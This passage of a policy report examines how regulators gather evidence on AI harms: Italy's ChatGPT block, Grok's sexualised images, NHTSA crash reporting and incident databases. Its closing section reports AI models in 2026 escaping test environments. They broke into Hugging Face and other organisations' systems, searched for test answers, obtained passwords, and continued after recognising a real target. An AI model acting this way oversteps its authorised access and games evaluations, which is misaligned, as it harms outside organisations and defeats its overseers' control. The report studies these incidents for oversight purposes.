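*Establish, Then Escape* argues that this reasoning could leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland's powers come from OpenAI's presence there, and it had none at the time. The article's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the court's approach, DeepSeek could end every pending national case by opening an EU office a month before the first fine.

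The court annulled the fine without needing to review the 2023 block, and it noted that the GDPR still lets national authorities take provisional measures when they need to act urgently. The annulment therefore does not show that the emergency order was a mistake, but it does limit what the Italian case can show about evidence. The Garante chose breaches that were easy to document and still lost its fine because of a dispute over which country should have imposed it.

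### What the ChatGPT block cost

The sudden block gave economists a natural experiment, because Italians lost ChatGPT while people in neighbouring countries kept it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Relative to the other countries, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

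Losing half the output of two days means losing one day's work, or about 5 per cent of the roughly 20 working days of the block, and the programmers may have made up some of it later. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Google searches for tools that get around internet restrictions, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. They concluded that people quickly found ways around the block, and that the disruption came partly from the time this took.

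Their later study, which used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code just after the block, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. One possible explanation is that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes, which were common in early 2023. Quoting the 50 per cent fall without this second result would misrepresent the block's effect.

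Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during Italy's ChatGPT block, share returns were about 9 per cent lower for Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI than for less exposed companies. That difference is far too large to reflect a month without one chatbot. Investors may have feared that Italy would go on to restrict AI more broadly, or the exposed companies may have done badly for other reasons.

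All these studies measure working life, so they offer little evidence about people who used a chatbot for company. In February 2023, the same month as the Italian order, Luka removed erotic role play from Replika worldwide. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and that some mourned it. Luka later restored the feature for existing users. A regulator that suddenly blocks a companion chatbot could cause similar distress among the lonely people it wants to protect.

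People could easily get around the block, which reduced both its harms and its benefits. A programmer who used Tor to reach ChatGPT lost little, but a 12-year-old could do the same and get no protection.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. They could reply to a woman's picture and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered image publicly under her post. Some of the people pictured were children. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and Musk also controls X.

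The requests and the resulting images were both visible on X, and the images were themselves the injury, so nobody needed a comparison group to establish that Grok had made them. The remaining disputes were over how many images there were and who was responsible for them.

Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could estimate how many there were, which they cannot do for private chatbot conversations. An early AI Forensics study, described in Computer Weekly, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

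The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also tested ChatGPT with invented 13-year-olds, made the largest estimate. In a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, it found that about 65 per cent were sexualised. That implies roughly 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. The group estimated that 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

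The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on about 100 images in the sample, each representing 230 in the full set. A count of 100 could easily be off by 20 in either direction by chance, so the real number was probably between 19,000 and 28,000, provided the reviewers judged the ages correctly. The figure of 3 million includes people in swimwear, and the researchers did not check whether the original photograph was already revealing or whether the person had agreed. The *New York Times* used a narrower definition and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

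The estimates differ by more than a million images, but any of them would have given a regulator reason to act. The precise number matters more for setting a fine than for deciding whether to act.

Governments moved quickly, though they did very different things:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom | Asked X to explain itself by 9 January |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
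| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Ordered xAI to stop producing and distributing the images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA |

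X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation on the network to paying subscribers, who could still use it. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February on condition that the safeguards kept working.

Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued to investigate, and tests that Reuters reported in early February justified its caution. Nine Reuters reporters had asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The change had reduced the spread of such images, because Grok's public account had largely stopped posting them, but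 the chatbot would still make them in private.

It was harder to settle who was responsible than what caused the harm. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which puts the blame on the user. But the user only typed the request, while xAI built the system that carried it out and X published the result. X's own changes showed that it could have refused such requests much earlier.

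British law treats the two businesses differently. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect their users from illegal content, so Ofcom could investigate X. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act does not cover every chatbot, and that the regulator could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images for a user in private. Later that month the government said it would close this gap.

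The Commission has a simpler question to answer, which is whether X assessed and reduced systemic risks before it added Grok's features in the EU. The DSA requires large platforms to do this, including for the spread of illegal content, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains. If X cannot show an adequate assessment, the Commission can find a breach without deciding how many of the 3 million images were illegal, much as it relied on the missing assessment for TikTok Lite.

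Neither Ofcom nor the Commission used its emergency power in January. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X under formal UK probe over Grok's sexualized images* that Ofcom was cautious about blocking measures from the start. The Commission said it could still impose interim measures if X failed to make meaningful changes. In *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a February reply to an information request, Ofcom confirmed that it had not issued X or xAI any formal notice of a breach. By then X had changed the feature under pressure from investigations, two national blocks and bad publicity, and no regulator can say which of these mattered most.

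### When acting first was defensible

The case for acting first was much stronger for Grok than for ChatGPT. At the average rate estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Grok posted about 1.1 million sexualised images during the four days Ofcom gave X to reply. People could copy these images, and no later ruling could recall the copies. Indonesians lost Grok for three weeks, but they could use another chatbot until it returned. With ChatGPT, the breach that prompted the order was already over, and OpenAI could have later put right most of the harm from another month of poor privacy notices.

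Indonesia and Malaysia blocked more than they needed to, since many people used Grok for purposes unrelated to photographs. California's order concerned only the images. The Commission had likewise threatened only one feature of TikTok Lite. A regulator can act this narrowly only if the harm comes from a feature that the company can switch off separately. That was true of Grok's image editing but is less likely to be true of a companion chatbot's tendency to flatter its users.

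A block also does less damage if the company knows how to end it. OpenAI received a list of conditions 12 days after the order and restored its service within three weeks of receiving it. Luka did not get its list until June, although it had described most of its planned changes in March. The Garante restricted DeepSeek in January 2025, after millions of people had downloaded it within days (Garante, 2026). The company had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026. A temporary order can become permanent in practice when a company refuses to negotiate, even if nobody has established how much harm its product does.

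In Italy, the courts gave the companies little protection against a hasty order. A foreign company has 60 days to appeal, twice as long as the ChatGPT block lasted, and the Court of Rome took more than a year to decide OpenAI's challenge to the fine. The only early check on the Garante's president was its own panel, which had to ratify an urgent order within 30 days. That makes Blengino's complaint more serious, because written reasons would have helped the panel and the public judge whether the urgency was justified.

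A regulator can go to a judge first and still act fast, as Ireland's data-protection authority did in 2024. In August it asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend the training, and the case ended in September when X made the suspension permanent. Britain's Online Safety Act also requires a court's approval for an interim order. A judge would probably have asked the Garante why it urgently needed to block ChatGPT ten days after OpenAI had fixed the fault.

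## Counting incidents: driverless-car crash reports and public AI incident databases

In most of the cases so far, officials learned about harm from journalists, lawyers or campaigners. Car regulators in the United States have a more dependable source, because since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and it can fine those that don't. A few governments have begun to require reports from developers of general-purpose AI models, but for most AI products the closest equivalent is a public database that volunteers or software compile from the news.

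### Which crashes companies must report

The requirement is called Standing General Order 2021-01, and it applies only to companies NHTSA has named. It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, like the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, like Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software handed back control just before the collision.

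Krisher (2021) reported that NHTSA's crash-reporting order went to 108 companies and broke with the agency's earlier reliance on voluntary guidelines. NHTSA has since relaxed the order. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a new five-day deadline for less serious crashes, and in 2025 NHTSA applied the same deadline to the most serious ones.

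| Type of crash | Deadline in 2021 | Deadline since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | One day | Five days |
| An airbag deploys | One day | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | One day | Five days for automated driving; no report for driver assistance |
| Other crashes in automated driving | Monthly | Monthly, unless another vehicle hit the automated one and did $1,000 of damage or less |

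NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. That is a good reason to relax the deadline. The change for towed vehicles is harder to defend, because a software fault that later kills someone could first appear in a crash that wrecks a bumper and injures nobody. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, objected that NHTSA should be strengthening the programme instead of cutting it back.

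The time allowed for reporting starts when a company receives notice of a crash, and a news story or lawsuit counts as notice even if the company has not verified it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that 110 companies will report about 9,100 crashes a year and spend two hours on each report. At NHTSA's estimate of wages, reports and updates cost the whole industry about $2.4 million a year, far less than the maximum fine.

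### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had run into emergency vehicles at crash scenes. By August 2023 its investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, 510 of which had come in through the order. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how they classified them:

| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
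|---|---|---|
| The Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| The cause was unclear | 131 | 4 |
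| Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on | 81 | 7 |

The investigators excluded the last three groups, which contained 377 crashes, including 15 of the 29 fatal ones. Counting every fatal crash in the file would have given more than twice the 13 on which NHTSA based its case.

Those 13 were among the crashes in which the Tesla drove into something ahead of it. For 109 crashes in that group, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. In the 135 incidents with data on braking, 82 per cent of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed the checks Autopilot used to make sure they were paying attention, so the checks were not working.

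NHTSA reached that conclusion without a crash rate, based on a repeated pattern, a mechanism that explained it, and a comparison with other carmakers' systems, most of which did more to keep drivers involved. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall every car with Autopilot, about two million vehicles, and sent them a software update with stronger controls.

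Four months later NHTSA opened a review of whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, and the agency was also concerned that drivers could easily reverse part of the fix. Twenty crashes might be an improvement, since the same three kinds of crash had produced 216 reports in the year to August 2023, or about 80 in a period of that length. But the count alone cannot show whether the recall succeeded, because some cars received the update late, some reports may not yet have arrived, and NHTSA did not know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update.

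In March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving copes with poor visibility to a stage that often precedes a recall. CBT News reports that the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's original case file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Two of the crash reports came from the manufacturer, and the other seven were filed under the order or appeared in the media. Nine crashes among millions of cars would be weak evidence of how often the system fails. They are more useful as a description of a fault that engineers can try to reproduce on a test track with glare and fog.

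NHTSA also considers much thinner evidence. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a file on Tesla's robotaxis in October because a member of the public had sent three video links. Opening the file commits NHTSA only to deciding whether to investigate.

### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

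Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging either, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor internet connection and had not told them what it showed.

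The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In a separate criminal case it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December and absorbed the rest of the company, so by 2026 regulators had no Cruise service to oversee.

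A single crash that began with another driver's mistake is weak evidence of how safe Cruise's cars were on average. But once Cruise had hidden the worst part of the crash, regulators had reason to doubt its other reports. NHTSA still relies mainly on companies' own accounts. In 2026 it rejected proposals for independent verification, which it thought would delay reports, and said it already checks companies' reports against police records, news stories and complaints.

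### Waymo and the school buses

The order covers only crashes, so a robotaxi can repeatedly drive dangerously without triggering a report. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, then found about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing them since the start of the school year, though no child was hurt.

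Waymo changed its software in November, but the district recorded at least five more violations after that. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The cameras caught further violations in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, opened its own inquiry.

Nobody knows how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, so the violations do not give a failure rate. Regulators did not need one, because every violation was an offence that could have killed a child, and the repeats after November showed that the first fix had failed. The Austin cameras worked as a reporting system should, although the school district had installed them to catch human drivers.

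Driverless cars can also get in the way of emergency crews without hitting anyone. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly deal with a "clear pattern" of this, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave.

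### Why crash counts need miles

When NHTSA published its first year of data in June 2022, Fox News reported that Waymo had 62 crashes and Cruise 23. Carmakers had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of those were Tesla's. Readers can't tell from these counts whether Waymo's vehicles were more dangerous than Cruise's, or Tesla's more dangerous than other carmakers', because the companies did not have to say how many vehicles they had or how far those vehicles drove.

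Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, warns that a carmaker whose vehicles send crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Better monitoring can therefore make a company look more dangerous. Tesla's cars send data automatically, but mostly only when an airbag or similar device has fired, so the company still misses crashes. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to police, so comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes by human drivers would make Tesla look about five times safer than it was.

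Accounting for mileage can reverse a comparison based on crash counts. Suppose Company A reports 60 injury crashes in 50 million miles and Company B reports five in two million. Company A has 12 times as many crashes, but its rate is 1.2 per million miles, about half of Company B's 2.5.

Chance affects both rates, but B's far more. If crashes happen independently, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The 95 per cent interval for B's average number of crashes is 1.62 to 11.67. If the average were 1.62, five or more crashes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 11.67, five or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing both limits by two million miles gives the interval for the rate.

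| Company | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 million | 1.2 | 0.92 to 1.54 |
| B | 5 | 2 million | 2.5 | 0.81 to 5.83 |

B could be almost five times as dangerous as A, or slightly safer. A regulator would have to wait for B to drive more miles to find out.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, with a confidence interval of about 40 to 99 per cent. Another study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims, which do not depend on whether anyone called the police. Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, and human drivers would have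 had about 26 over the same distance.

One objection to these comparisons is that Waymo's employees wrote or co-wrote both studies. Another is that police never hear about many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many to add to the human total, and a high estimate makes Waymo look safer by comparison. This matters little for serious crashes, which are hard to conceal. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo may have a smaller advantage over a sober driver in a new one. The results are also weak evidence about safety on motorways or in snow, where Waymo had hardly carried passengers. Most of these objections concern the size of Waymo's advantage, and only a very large error would remove it altogether.

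Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that passes every test, since 3 ÷ 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A raw count of deaths can also mislead about cause. A count of fatal crashes involving driverless cars would include one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

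NHTSA refused in 2026 to add mileage to the order, describing it as an early-warning system that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It pointed out that it can demand mileage once it investigates. Its investigators used similar figures in an inquiry, closed in April 2026, into a Tesla feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. Electrek reports that a fraction of 1 per cent of millions of sessions had ended in an incident. That could still mean thousands of incidents, so their mildness probably mattered at least as much to the decision to close the inquiry as their rarity. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that none involved a major crash or an airbag deployment, and that Tesla had updated the software.

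The refusal is reasonable if the aim is only to find defects, but it leaves the public unable to compare companies that do not publish their mileage. A proposed rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, might help. Under it, NHTSA would choose measures for tracking the safety of automated driving.

### Databases compiled from the news

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, relies on the public to submit links to news stories about events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors decide whether each story qualifies and group all the stories about one event under a single incident number. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses the database's figures, reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before.

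The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead. It takes articles from a news service that processes about 150,000 English-language stories a day, and uses language models to pick out those about AI harms and group them by event. It typically adds hundreds of events a month, so its totals are far higher than those of the AI Incident Database. It also includes hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but have not yet done so.

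NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports a year from one industry in the United States, while the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents of every kind worldwide in 2024. The two databases collect and define incidents differently, which is why their totals differ so much and why neither total measures how much harm AI does. Many of the crashes are trivial or someone else's fault, but the gap gives some idea of how much a database misses when it depends on journalists.

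Journalists are more likely to report a death than a wrongly refused benefit claim, and more likely to name a famous chatbot than an obscure one. A harm that only Indonesian newspapers cover may never reach a monitor that reads only English. The AI Incident Database's 56 per cent increase may partly reflect publicity, as with the surge of reports about benoxaprofen.

Duplicates are another problem. Software may count one event twice if two newspapers describe it differently, or merge two similar lawsuits into one. Human editors make fewer such mistakes, but they still have to decide what counts as a single incident. Grok's sexualised images could reasonably be one incident, because one feature produced them all, or about 3 million, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate. If they are counted as one, a chart of incident counts gives them the same weight as a single wrongful arrest,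 so it doesn't show how much harm was done.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that the databases often lack the technical information engineers would need to prevent similar incidents, partly because AI companies contribute little. The databases can still reveal that a type of harm exists, as a doctor's first report of a drug reaction can. Regulators can use the entries to decide what to investigate, as long as nobody treats the total number as evidence of a trend.

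### How drug regulators look for signals

Drug regulators also hold large files of reports without knowing how many people took each drug. One of their standard tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares a drug's reports with the reports on other drugs. An analyst sorts all the reports into four groups:

| | Suspected reaction | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* | *b* |
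| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

The ratio is:

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

The top of the ratio is the share of the drug's reports that mention the suspected reaction, and the bottom is the same share for all other drugs. If twice as many people start taking the drug, *a* and *b* should both double and the ratio should stay the same, so the method doesn't require a count of the people taking the drug.

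The same calculation would work for chatbots if a regulator collected complaints about all of them. Suppose 30 of 200 complaints about one chatbot concern self-harm, compared with 100 of 2,000 complaints about its competitors. Those shares are 15% and 5%, so the ratio is 3. Stephen Evans and colleagues, who described the method for British drug regulators in 2001, treated a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there were at least three reports and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. The self-harm complaints about this chatbot would easily meet all three criteria.

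A ratio of 3 means that self-harm makes up an unusually large share of complaints about the chatbot, not that the chatbot triples the risk of self-harm. A chatbot with excellent billing and few technical faults would have a higher ratio than a badly run competitor, even if both led to self-harm equally often, because it would attract fewer other complaints. A regulator can use the ratio to decide what to investigate, but needs a proper study to measure the risk.

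Publicity can distort the ratio. Suppose a lawsuit against the chatbot makes the news, and 60 more people report cases of self-harm that they would otherwise not have reported. Self-harm now accounts for 90 of 260 complaints, and the ratio rises from 3 to 6.9 although the chatbot has not changed. A surge in unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If a price rise had instead produced 400 more complaints about billing, the original 30 self-harm complaints would make up only 5 per cent of the total, and the ratio would fall to 1.

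Something similar happened in New Zealand after 2007, when the maker of a thyroid medicine changed its inactive ingredients. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of bad reactions in about 30 years, but it received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, although the active ingredient was the same. Researchers later found that after television coverage of the drug, people became more likely to report the symptoms mentioned in the coverage. An analyst can partly correct for this by calculating the ratio separately for reports that arrived before the publicity. That is rarely possible with companion chatbots, because hardly anyone was collecting complaints before the first lawsuits.

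The ratio would be even less reliable for databases compiled from the news, because newspapers rarely report routine complaints, and the ratio can't be calculated properly without them.

### Designing a reporting system for AI

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and identified seven choices that a designer has to make. Applied to the two main systems described here, they look like this:

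| Design choice | NHTSA's order | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: learning or accountability | Mainly accountability, by finding defects | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, to a regulator | Anyone, to independent editors |
| Safety, security or rights | Safety | Mainly safety and rights |
| How close to harm an event must come | A crash | Harm or near harm |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory, with fines | Voluntary |
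| Whether the reporter stays anonymous | No | If they wish |
| What happens next | Publication, and sometimes an investigation or recall | Publication |

The choice of purpose limits most of the other choices. An engineer who expects a fine will not voluntarily report a mistake, so Wei and Heim conclude that one system can rarely serve both purposes well. American aviation has separate systems. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots and other staff can also report their own errors to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which removes names and has no power to punish. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use those reports for enforcement. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

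Incident reporting is particularly good at collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. These are much more common than injuries. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. Regulators who collect only reports of major harm therefore have very little to learn from. NHTSA nevertheless declined in 2026 to collect near misses, because of the extra work for companies. The Austin school bus incidents are an argument against that decision, though a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm the agency with reports of sudden stops and false alarms.

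AI companies probably would not join a voluntary scheme like NASA's. When American railways got one, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI developers compete fiercely and already keep many technical details to themselves, and their staff have almost no unions like those that help run some of aviation's other schemes. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend making reports compulsory only for a short, precisely defined list of severe harms and leaving the rest voluntary.

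The definitions need care because companies look for gaps in them. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. A rule for chatbots that covered only deaths "caused by" the product would have a similar gap, since a company could nearly always deny that its product was the cause. NHTSA avoids this by requiring a report whenever someone alleges a crash and the system was on.

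Designers also have to decide how much to publish. NHTSA releases its data every month, but lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would often need those details to judge whether the software was at fault. Tesla has routinely asked NHTSA to withhold them, arguing that competitors could use them. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November that an investigation had found three more deadly crashes involving cars whose Tesla software was reportedly on. It also reported that the redactions limited what the public could learn about such cases.

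Privacy and candour are better reasons for secrecy than competition. Transcripts of a suicidal teenager's conversations should not appear in a public file, and companies that fear lawsuits may write less down if their reports will be published. In one survey, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. But if a law gave AI companies the same protection for everything they report, families like the Raines could lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect confidential accounts of near misses and leave records of injuries open to the courts.

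Chatbot harms are also more scattered than car crashes. A school nurse, a hospital or a coroner may know about an injury that the company has never heard of. Wei and Heim suggest looking at pesticides, where American officials combine reports from farm workers, doctors, poison centres and several agencies. Combining reports works only if somebody has time to read them. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and NHTSA's staff needed two years to sort 956 crashes of one company's cars.

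## Unauthorised actions by AI models in 2026: company disclosures and government responses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing that their models had acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission. AI developers then had almost no duty to report such incidents, although companies had been required to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. California had the only American law in force that required developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, and the state said the law did not cover the first big case.

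The evidence on what happened is much better than in the chatbot lawsuits. The companies' logs record what each model did, so nobody has to guess whether the product caused the event. Regulators know far less about how often models take unauthorised actions and how many incidents the companies have missed or not disclosed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agent was running on its models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

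Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products.

Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. But OpenAI had seen earlier signs. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security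 problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in about ten days after it began, but eight weeks after the first warning signs. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, an outsider might have asked about those signs in June, though its staff would first have had to recognise that the signs mattered. The company published a full technical report in August, on the same day as an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and called the incident a "warning shot".

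### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six runs. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and obtained a security company's passwords.

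The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is a reasonable account of how the incidents began, but a weaker defence of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real. That recognition did not lead it to stop. A newer research model did stop, but one run is little evidence that newer models are safer.

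Britain's AISI reported the next case itself on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs (21 per cent). The rate in Anthropic's own review was about one in 23,500. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because AISI deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the public version of Claude would do this, because both sets of tests ran without that version's cyber safeguards.

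Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, the company found a batch the search had missed, including a fourth break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases of similar or greater severity.

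Those 481 million transcripts are not a useful denominator, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and many of them came from work unrelated to hacking. The second search also relied partly on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

The incidents disclosed on 9 October were less serious, but more embarrassing because several involved government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on an outside server, and worked around restrictions to reach data. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations involved.

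Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a test model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems.

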